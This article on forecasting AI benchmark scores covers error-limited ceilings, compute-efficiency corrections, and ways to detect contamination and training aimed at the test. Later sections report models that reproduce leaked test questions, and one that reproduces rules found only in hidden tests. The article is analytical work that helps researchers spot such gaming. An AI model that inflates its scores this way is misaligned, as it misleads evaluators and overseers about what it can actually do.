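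Epoch AI's own error estimates show how much an audit's thoroughness matters. After an early second review of a random sample of problems, Epoch AI reported errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The final figure across all tiers was 42%. A forecaster relying on these reports would have set the ceiling at 95%, then 67%, then 58%.

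Technical failures can also lower the maximum score a model can reach in a single run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that 3 of 48 problems counted as wrong for Gemini 3 Pro because its servers kept returning errors, so the model could not have scored above 94% in that run. The same page describes a grading fault that had denied five model configurations credit for a correct answer, lowering each configuration's score by about 2 points.

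*FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that experts marked 7 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question authors. This implies a ceiling of about 96.5%, and GPT-6 Astra already scores 96.0%. The true ceiling may be a little higher, since disagreement doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong, but this benchmark can show almost no further improvement.

The rate for Humanity's Last Exam is much less certain. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. The revised and unsettled questions should not all be counted as unanswerable, because that would put the ceiling at 27%, well below the 65% that Claude Fable 5.1 has scored with tools. Many of the revisions may concern only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect the score.

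The changes in scores give a better estimate. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on the verified version overall, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up 18% (7/40) to 33% (10/30) of the test. The range is rough because some of the gain may have come from other revisions or from leaving out unsettled questions.

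MMLU's ceiling is also below 100%. Land and Bikel cite work by Gema and colleagues showing that MMLU has enough label errors to change how models rank. Without a reliable estimate of the error rate, a forecaster can still use the highest observed score as a lower limit on the ceiling. Ruan and colleagues list a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, so a ceiling of 80% is too low.

Some audits report the share of flagged questions that are flawed, which is not the benchmark's overall error rate. *Fantastic Bugs* reports that up to 84% of flagged questions had real flaws, but its method flags only the 50 most suspicious. Land and Bikel's wider search flagged 874 of 19,164 questions, and 81% of the flagged questions and 3% of the unflagged ones were mislabeled or had no clear best answer. These figures imply an overall error rate of about 6.6%, with nearly half of the flawed questions unflagged.

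### When models pass the limit

A model may still be able to pass a faulty benchmark item, as SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the benchmark's 500. In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes that didn't use a particular implementation. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

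The best score had reached 97% by September 2026, so a model passed at least 67 or so of those 82 tasks, and its value of m was at least 0.8. If the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 84%.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One likely reason is that the model had trained on the solutions. On one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included roughly which software release had introduced it. Some faulty tasks are very difficult rather than impossible. One requires a function named get_annotation, a name that a strong model could conceivably guess.

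Other faults raise scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier work showing that agents can pass 5.3% of the Verified tasks without fixing the problem, because the tests are too weak. This affects a forecast differently from a wrong answer key, since it gives weaker models undeserved points too.

The ceiling also depends on what an auditor counts as a flaw. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated public SWE-bench Verified scores after removing flawed tasks. Removing the tasks with major flaws raised the score of an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.2% to 84.1%, and also removing those with minor flaws raised it to 90.8%.

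SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, had similar problems. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 34.1% broken. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%.

Weak tests explain only part of the excess. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. Removing those from the 34.1% leaves 24.7% that should be hard or impossible to pass, which implies a ceiling of about 75%. The best model still scored 5 points above that. One minus the error rate is therefore a reasonable low estimate of a coding benchmark's ceiling, but a poor upper limit.

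### Ceilings that move

A fitted curve can also flatten because of the methods developers were using at the time, even if the test still has plenty of room for higher scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates how the best attainable score at a fixed model size changed from 2022 to 2026. It again fits the 0.98 quantile, this time as a function of parameter count and release date.

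| Benchmark | 13-billion-parameter boundary, start | End | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 | 1.8 |

Small models' scores on MATH Level 5 initially leveled off at 3%, which a forecaster could easily have mistaken for a ceiling. The boundary rose much more slowly on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear advantage. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to MMLU-Pro depending more on stored knowledge and MATH more on reasoning. This is plausible because small models can store fewer facts. Training aimed at mathematics tests could also account for part of the rise on MATH.

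The starting figure of 0.03 is only approximate because it comes from a simple model with one smooth trend over time and one late shift. But no reasonable error in that figure would make the change on MATH Level 5 small. A ceiling based on what models of a certain size have achieved is valid only for the methods used to build those models, whereas one based on faulty questions stays the same until someone revises the test.

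### A ceiling hidden in the predictor

An observational scaling law can have a low ceiling even when its sigmoid can reach 100%. Its inputs are benchmark scores, which can't exceed 1, so the weighted sum inside the sigmoid has a maximum too. Ruan and colleagues' formula for AgentBench shows the effect. For a model with a perfect score on all seven inputs, each contribution equals its weight:

| Input | Weight |
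|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.34 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.82 |
| HellaSwag | 0.32 |
| Winogrande | 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 |
| GSM8K | −0.42 |
| HumanEval | 2.63 |
| Constant | −6.37 |
| Total | 0.46 |

The sigmoid of 0.46 is 0.613. With the fitted h of 0.99, the forecast is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.613 = 0.62 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. Better all-round scores can't raise the forecast much further. Because GSM8K has a negative weight, a higher forecast would require the model to do worse at arithmetic, and even a GSM8K score of zero would raise it only to 0.71.

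GPT-4's published scores, combined with any GSM8K score from 90% to 100%, give a forecast of about 0.38. That is 0.24 below this limit, so the forecast for any later model can be at most 0.24 higher. Perfect inputs correspond to an equivalent compute of about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the Llama-2 chat models, and the formula gives the same forecast for every model beyond that.

The size of the problem varies between targets. Adding up the published weights in the same way gives these forecasts for a model with perfect inputs:

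| Target | Total | Highest forecast with perfect inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| AgentBench | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K, plain examples | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Questions in Persian | 2.28 | 0.91 |
| Word unscrambling | 2.48 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 5.10 | 0.99 |

The chain-of-thought formula has no practical limit, because its weights are large compared with its constant. The AgentBench formula was fitted to models with low scores, so the data did not constrain the upper range of its curve. Ruan and colleagues note that scores on single benchmarks such as HellaSwag and Winogrande level off quickly for large models, though combining several benchmarks only delays this.

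Faulty questions in the inputs lower the limit further. If every input had a ceiling of 95%, the AgentBench total would be 6.83 × 0.95 − 6.37 = 0.12, and the highest forecast would drop from 0.62 to 0.53. Forecasters can avoid this limit by replacing saturated inputs with harder tests, or by using Elo ratings or a capability score that is continually updated with new benchmarks.

### Choosing the ceiling in practice

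A forecaster should fit the curve with several plausible ceilings and report the range of forecasts. Suppose a lenient audit of the benchmark in the opening example finds 5% of its questions faulty and a strict one finds 15%. The corresponding ceilings of 0.95 and 0.85 give forecasts of 0.81 and 0.76 at 10^24 FLOP, and 0.93 and 0.84 at 10^25. If models might have learned the faulty answers, or if the questions judged faulty might only be difficult, the forecaster should also include a ceiling of 1, which raises the upper forecast at 10^25 to 0.97.

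A candidate ceiling below the best score so far is wrong for forecasting the published score, even if it came from a careful audit. Fitting the ceiling to the data makes sense only when many models lie well beyond the curve's midpoint, and those models should be recent enough to reflect current training methods.

If results are available for each question, the cleanest solution is to remove the faulty questions and fit the curve to the rest, with a ceiling of 100%. The forecast then describes performance on sound questions only. Converting it to the published score requires a separate estimate of how many faulty questions the new model will pass. Results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that a model can pass most of them.

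## Judging small models that depart from the compute trend

Microsoft's Phi-1.5 used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP of training compute and scored 44% on MMLU. Pythia-1B used more compute, 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, but scored 24%, no better than guessing. As with BLOOM and Qwen1.5-14B, any curve that rises with compute will miss at least one of these two scores by about 10 points or more.

A residual this large means that something other than total training compute had a big effect. The small model may have had better data, help from a larger model, or an unusual split of compute between model size and data. Alternatively, the developer may have trained it for the benchmark. The cause matters for forecasting because it affects whether the developer's next, larger model will beat the trend too.

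### Phi-2 in the GSM8K formula

Equivalent compute puts a number on how unusual a model is. The formula that Ruan and colleagues published for GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting gives these values for Phi-2, the successor to Phi-1.5:

| Benchmark | Phi-2's score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.5792 | 5.03 | 2.91 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.6101 | 2.04 | 1.24 |
| HellaSwag | 0.7492 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
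| Winogrande | 0.7348 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.4424 | 1.75 | 0.77 |
| XWinograd | 0.5267 | −2.39 | −1.26 |
| HumanEval | 0.4939 | 2.58 | 1.27 |
| Constant | | | −4.77 |

The unrounded total is 0.81, which gives a forecast accuracy of 69%. The equivalent compute follows from the Llama-2 line for this task:

log10(C/10^21) = (0.81 + 5.53)/2.04 = 3.11

That is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 56 times the 2.27 × 10^22 that Phi-2 actually used.

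The negative weight on XWinograd, the multilingual test, inflates the factor of 56. Phi-2 scored 53% on it, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and this low score raises its equivalent compute. If Phi-2 had matched Llama-2 7B's 75% on XWinograd and kept its other scores, its equivalent compute would be 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 30 times what it used. The formula for GSM8K with plain examples gives XWinograd a weight of only 0.13 and puts Phi-2 at 27 times its actual compute. A factor of about 30 is therefore easier to defend than 56, though it is still very large.

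Phi's advantage also extends to BIG-Bench Hard, which was not one of the input benchmarks. Principal components predicted its average score there better than compute did, so whatever raised its scores on the input benchmarks seems to have raised this one by a similar amount. A lucky result or a leak of one test is unlikely to have raised them all, but broad training on benchmark-like questions could have.

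### Filtered data, synthetic data and distillation

The formula 6ND counts every training token equally, whether it comes from a textbook or a spam page. Developers can train a better model on the same number of tokens by filtering out poor text or by having another model write or rewrite the training data. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher.

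Observational data can't separate these causes, since developers change many things at once. Controlled experiments can. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter architecture on 21 billion tokens each time, about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, and changed only the data. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

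| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb, pages rated low for educational quality | 8.83 |
| FineWeb, pages rated high | 11.82 |
| DCLM, another filtered web collection | 13.77 |
| Half high-rated FineWeb, half web text rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.31 |

Changing only the filtering, from high-rated FineWeb to DCLM, added 2 points at no extra training compute. Increasing the model from 1.2 to 6.2 billion parameters on the mathematics mixture added only 1.5 points and took about five times the compute. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of compute, because the larger model had only 3.4 tokens per parameter and would have gained more from a better split between parameters and tokens. Part of the gain from mathematics problems may also come from their resemblance to GSM8K, which is one of the 12 benchmarks.

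The model that rewrote the text didn't have to be large. The trained model scored 15.31 when a 1-billion-parameter model did the rewriting and 14.76 when a 27-billion-parameter model did. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the form of the text rather than from the knowledge of a much stronger model.

The uncounted compute depends heavily on the generator's size, however. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the rewritten text is about as long as the original 10.5 billion tokens, the small generator uses roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a little over a quarter of the training compute. The large generator uses about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, more than seven times the training compute. Neither figure includes training the generator itself.

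The benefit of synthetic data depends on its type and on whether it is mixed with web text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone gave a notably higher loss. The web text was unfiltered, so the speed-up over well-filtered web text would probably be smaller.

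Kang and colleagues measured loss on general English text, including Wikipedia, so their poor result for textbook-style data doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of the Phi series, which pioneered this kind of data. A model trained on tidy explanations could predict ordinary web pages badly and still do well on exam questions. They also found that the advantage of mixing in one-third textbook-style data seemed to shrink as models grew, so a large model may not gain as much from a recipe as a small one did.

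A forecaster can therefore learn little about the size of the effect from the label "synthetic data." *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of rephrased web data, found that the quality of the source text, the match between its style and the intended use, and the diversity of the output each helped only modestly on its own.

Distillation can produce even larger apparent savings. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model, for about 3% of BERT's training compute. DistilBERT therefore appears more than 30 times as efficient, but someone had to train BERT first, and adding that compute brings the total to 103% of BERT's. Which figure applies depends on whether the developer already has a teacher model to imitate, and a developer planning a model stronger than any existing one does not.

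### Overtraining

Overtraining is a major cause of departures from the trend for many other small models, but it doesn't explain Phi-1.5's advantage over Pythia-1B, because Pythia had more tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama-3 8B at about 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla, a model designed to get the lowest loss for its compute. Developers accept the extra training cost because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

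An overtrained model looks strong for its size but weak for its compute. Llama-3 8B scored 66% on MMLU, 23 points more than Llama-2 7B, which is almost the same size. Llama-2 70B used only 17% more compute than Llama-3 8B and scored 70%. Llama-3 8B would therefore have a large positive residual when scores are plotted against parameter count, but might have a negative one when they are plotted against compute.

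The usual correction replaces a model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss. It starts from a formula for the loss that treats model size and data separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Let l be the part of the loss above E, so l = A/N^α + B/D^β. At the cheapest split, a 1% increase in parameters reduces the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens, which means that α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. Solving for N and D gives the correction that Pimpale and colleagues used:

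N_opt = (A(α + β)/(lβ))^(1/α)

D_opt = (B(α + β)/(lα))^(1/β)

C_opt = 6 × N_opt × D_opt

Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, published the constants A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 in 2022. Pimpale and colleagues also cite a 2024 replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, which refined them to A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the two sets give:

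| Quantity | Hoffmann constants | Replication constants |
|---|---|---|
| A/N^α | 0.175 | 0.173 |
| B/D^β | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| l | 0.259 | 0.205 |
| N_opt | 26 billion | 34 billion |
| D_opt | 2.3 trillion | 0.64 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter at the optimum | 89 | 19 |
| C_opt (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The Hoffmann constants imply that Llama-3 8B used twice the compute needed to reach its loss, and the replication constants imply that it used 5.5 times the compute needed. The two sets of constants predict different gains from training a small model on trillions of extra tokens. The replication constants are more consistent with the familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

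This choice can change the sign of a residual. The earlier curve, which passes through 30% at 10^22 FLOP and 50% at 10^23 with a floor of 25%, predicts an MMLU score for Llama-3 8B of 79% from raw compute, 70% after the Hoffmann correction and 54% after the other correction. The model's actual score differs from these predictions by −13, −3 and +13 points respectively. The curve is only illustrative, but a forecaster who uses one set of constants without checking another could easily mistake an ordinary model for an exceptional one.

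The correction makes Phi-2 harder to explain. Phi-2 was trained on more than 500 tokens per parameter, and correcting its compute with the Hoffmann constants reduces it to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Applying the same correction to the Llama-2 models raises the factor of 56 to about 70.

### Whether overtrained models stay predictable

Overtrained models seem to remain predictable as long as the forecast accounts for the ratio of tokens to parameters, as the Apple researchers' formula does with separate terms for N and D. But the runs in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* used at most 350 billion tokens, about 2% of what Llama-3 8B was trained on, so they don't show that the formula holds for such an extreme case.

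*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* treats a poor split as a penalty on performance. Near the optimum, the penalty grows with the square of log r, where r measures how far the split is from the best one. Being off by a factor of four therefore carries about four times the penalty of being off by a factor of two. Small departures hardly matter, but a model family that stays far from the optimum loses a substantial part of its effective compute.

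There is also some evidence that the correction improves fits on released models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) related compute to time horizon in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the 8B model had about 1,875 tokens per parameter and the 405B model about 37. After allowing for different starting levels, a single slope for both families explained 90.6% of the remaining variation with raw compute and 94.9% with corrected compute. The correction also reduced the levelling-off among the largest models. The improvement is modest and based on 30 data points, most of them estimated from benchmark scores, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

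### How fast the required compute has fallen

A small model can also score above a trend fitted to older models just because it is newer. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given score, so a forecaster should compare the model's residual with the progress expected since those older models came out.

Ho and colleagues estimated this rate with the equation

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

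They estimated k from families with a single recipe to isolate the effect of compute, and got an average of 0.168 across three Llama families. With this k, b rose by 0.297 a year among the best non-distilled models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor depends heavily on k. It is 4 using only the Llama 2 family and 20 using only Llama 3.1.

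Other estimates cover different kinds of progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, with the data and model size held constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far.

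| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute |
|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6× |
| Gundlach, with better use of data | 2.2× |
| Study of 231 models | 2.7× (95% interval 1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) |

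The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which fits the middle of the table. MIRI's figures are probably too high for an ordinary model, because unusually efficient models influence them most. Gundlach's lower figure is too low for a developer that has also improved its data. Gundlach points out that the data gains may be specific to one test, since they come from HellaSwag scores and the filtered text may suit that test.

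These rates may not apply equally to small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with compute, which would mean that small models gained less. One was the move from older recurrent networks to transformers. Epoch AI reports that in the study's experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. But applying these results to modern training runs required extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, and the contest that Gundlach analysed showed slightly larger gains for smaller models.

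Over two years, a threefold yearly gain multiplies effective compute by 9, and a tenfold yearly gain multiplies it by 100. On the curve used above, the forecast for a new 10^22 FLOP model would be 49% at the threefold rate and 83% at the tenfold rate, compared with 30% without adjustment. A forecaster can't use such an uncertain rate to decide whether one model is a few points better than expected.

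The rates are still good enough to rule out general progress as the whole explanation for Phi-2. Microsoft released it about five months after Meta released Llama-2. Even at 60 times a year, progress over that period amounts to a factor of 5.5, well short of 30.

### Assessing a new small model

A forecaster who finds a small model far from the trend can work through these steps:

1. Find the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the release date. If the developer started from an existing model, add that model's pre-training tokens, as Ruan and colleagues did for CodeLlama.
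2. Find out how the developer made the data: how it filtered the text, what share is synthetic, which model generated it, and whether a larger model acted as teacher.
3. Convert the compute of every model in the fit, not just the unusual one, to the least compute that reaches the same loss. Repeat with a second set of constants.
4. Compare the model with others released at about the same time, or allow for a range of yearly efficiency gains.
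5. Calculate the residual, or the equivalent compute, for several benchmarks. A similar advantage on all of them suggests a better recipe. An advantage on one suggests specialisation or training aimed at that test.

Distilled models should usually be left out of a fit from compute to score. Ho and colleagues dropped them because their capability may depend heavily on compute that isn't part of their own training run, and they note that large amounts of synthetic data can cause the same problem. Models with unknown token counts should also be left out, since their compute would be a guess. The forecaster should set these rules before looking at the residuals, because removing models that fit badly would make the curve look more accurate than it is.

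An observational scaling law uses capability instead of compute, so it doesn't need the same exclusions. Phi's unusual mix of skills helps determine the weights if its benchmark scores are sound.

If a small model beats the compute trend because its developer filtered the training data or rewrote text with a small generator, a forecaster can reasonably start by assuming that the developer's larger model will have the same advantage. If the advantage came from distillation, the forecaster should expect it to shrink as the larger model approaches the teacher model's level.

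## Detecting benchmark-targeted training and leaked test questions

A model can also score above its forecast because of contamination, training on the test task, or selective reporting. Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the training data. Training on the test task means using material that resembles the benchmark, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions, but not the benchmark's own questions. Selective reporting means that the developer tested many variants of a model and published only the highest score.

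Researchers disagree about how to judge training on the test task. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and treats it as a way to deceive evaluators. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, say it is not malpractice and is probably unavoidable.

All three practices can raise one score without changing others. Suppose a rule forecasts that a model will score 60% on each of two similar mathematics tests.

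- If the model has memorised a fifth of the first test's questions, it gains only on those it would have got wrong. That adds 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 points, on the first test and nothing on the second.
- If the developer trained it on material in the first test's format, it gains on tests that share the format and much less on others.
- If the developer tried ten variants that all have a true accuracy of 60%, the best score on a 250-question test will be about 4.8 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. The winning variant has no expected advantage on the second test.

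If a developer tests 100 equally good variants and reports the best score, luck will inflate that score by about 2.5 standard errors. That is about 4 points on a 1,000-question test, so selection can't explain a 10-point excess there. On a 30-problem exam, picking the best of only ten variants would inflate the score by about 14 points, which is enough to explain such an excess.

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often publish agent scores with very little information about the prompts, tools and sampling behind them. This makes selective reporting hard to rule out, but isn't evidence of it. Selection can also happen during development. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same held-out test as one way test information can reach a model, even if no test question enters the training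 data.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of training on the test task with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from around then began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pre-training. For each benchmark they fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

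Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point on the log-compute scale where scores start to rise, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. So θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" tested a set of language models, fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data, and tested them again. The fine-tuning data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot, often from chance level, while newer ones gained little.

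Almost none of the gap remained. In a second regression with a more flexible compute trend, the newer models' advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The MMLU estimate is quite precise, but the GSM8K data are still compatible with a gap of up to 6 points in either direction.

Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models produced a gap much like the original one, and fine-tuning all the models afterwards removed it. In the second, the researchers changed the question format. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, without showing the model a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage under this scoring, but when the researchers rewrote both tests with lettered options, a gap about as large as MMLU's appeared.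 When they scored MMLU without listing the options, its gap vanished. Leaked questions don't explain this pattern well. Newer models seem to be better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more.

Tuning also lowered the compute at which MMLU ability appeared to emerge. Among the older models, scores began to rise at around 10^22 FLOP. After training on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth as much compute. A straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before tuning and 95% after. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not remove the jump. A developer whose small models score at chance could therefore tune them on the task and extend the resulting trend, but the forecast would then apply to a tuned model.

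The adjustment was less complete on five harder benchmarks, for which the researchers reused the same tuned models:

| Benchmark | Reduction in the gap | Gap left (points) | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 33% | More than 1 | Yes |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40% | 1.5 | No |
| GPQA | Nearly all | 0.2 or less | No |
| MUSR | Nearly all | 0.2 or less | No |

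Part of the remaining gap on MMLU-Pro probably arises because its questions have ten options, while most of the tuning questions had four. Cutting the MMLU-Pro questions to four options reduced the gap to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. Some of what is left could be real progress.

After tuning, the Pythia, Llama-2 and Qwen1.5 families followed very similar compute trends on MMLU and GSM8K. Some of the large differences between families at equal compute, such as the one between GPT-NeoX-20B and Qwen1.5-4B, may therefore come from preparation for multiple-choice tests. The improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute was also only about a sixth as large after tuning as before.

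### Testing for a shift after the exam date

An outsider who can't fine-tune the models can compare scores on two related tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this with AIME 2025 and MATH-500, an older set of competition problems. If both scores are sigmoids of compute, their logits should be related by a straight line:

logit(AIME 2025) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × P

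P is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for earlier ones. All the models came out after MATH-500, so any of them could have trained on it, but only the later group could have trained on AIME 2025. A positive γ means later models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict.

Zhang and colleagues estimated a positive shift using 90 models, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They conclude that no clear evidence shows inflated AIME scores, but modest contamination is possible.

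The test could have missed a fairly large effect. A p-value of 0.15 puts the estimate about 1.4 standard errors above zero, so the 95% interval extends to about 2.4 times the estimate. The size of that upper limit in percentage points depends on how widely the models scatter around the line. If the two groups were equal in size and the scatter had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that takes a model from 50% to 57%. With a standard deviation of 1, the shift would have to take the model from 50% to 64%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so sampling error alone gives a single run at 50% accuracy a standard error of about 0.37 on this scale.

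The test also measures an average over the whole later group. If one model in ten had trained on the answers and gone from 50% to 82%, the average shift would be only 0.15 on the logit scale, or less than 4 percentage points. Some models in the later group can't have been contaminated. *USA* (2026) dates the exam's two papers to 6 and 12 February, and a model released that month had probably finished most of its training before either date.

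General tuning for competition mathematics would raise both scores but barely change γ. If α is −2 and β is 1, a model that scores 90% on MATH-500 should score 55% on AIME 2025. If tuning adds 0.7 to both logits, the scores rise to 95% and 71%, and the model is still on the line. A positive γ would not prove contamination, since a new training method might help more with AIME's harder problems than with MATH-500.

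### Fresh and altered questions

A more direct check is to test models on new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the benchmark's. GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, was an early example. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) notes that some models scored up to 8% lower on it than on GSM8K.

New competitions supply fresh questions every year, but their difficulty varies. *MathArena* (2025) adjusts for this by treating a model's scores in two years as equal if they would have placed it at the same percentile of human contestants. Many models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 results implied, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40% better. This is stronger evidence of contamination than the shift test provides, but it concerns the 2024 exam. It is consistent with the finding of no clear inflation on AIME 2025, which was new when MathArena used it.

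A recent test can still contain leaked questions, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out. New questions also don't remove the advantage a model gains from training on the kind of task being tested. Hugging Face chose GPQA and MUSR for its second leaderboard partly because it considered them uncontaminated, yet newer models had an advantage on both, which disappeared when older and newer models received the same tuning.

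Researchers can check coding agents for benchmark-targeted training by altering existing tasks. DeepSWE has 113 software tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its developers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them and updates the tests to match. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They suggest that the models overfit to familiar tasks, but the altered tasks may simply be harder. To separate the two explanations, they would need to test a model that had certainly never trained for DeepSWE. If its score also dropped by 13 points, greater difficulty could explain most of the decline in the other two models.

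Qin and colleagues have more specific evidence on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output while solving the task included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model to list the instructions it had been given. Kimi K3.1 Pro's list included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted the cases in both tests, and some may be good guesses. One list, for example, included the vocal ranges for a Bach-style harmony, which are fairly standard. An earlier report that Qin and colleagues were replicating has a more convincing result. When its researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model's output still followed the old rule.

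### Base models that recite the test

Qin and colleagues also found direct evidence of leaks in pre-training. They gave base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them continue writing after the answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. In one case, a model even reproduced a spelling mistake from HumanEval. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, its options and its answer all matched. They then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong:

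| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

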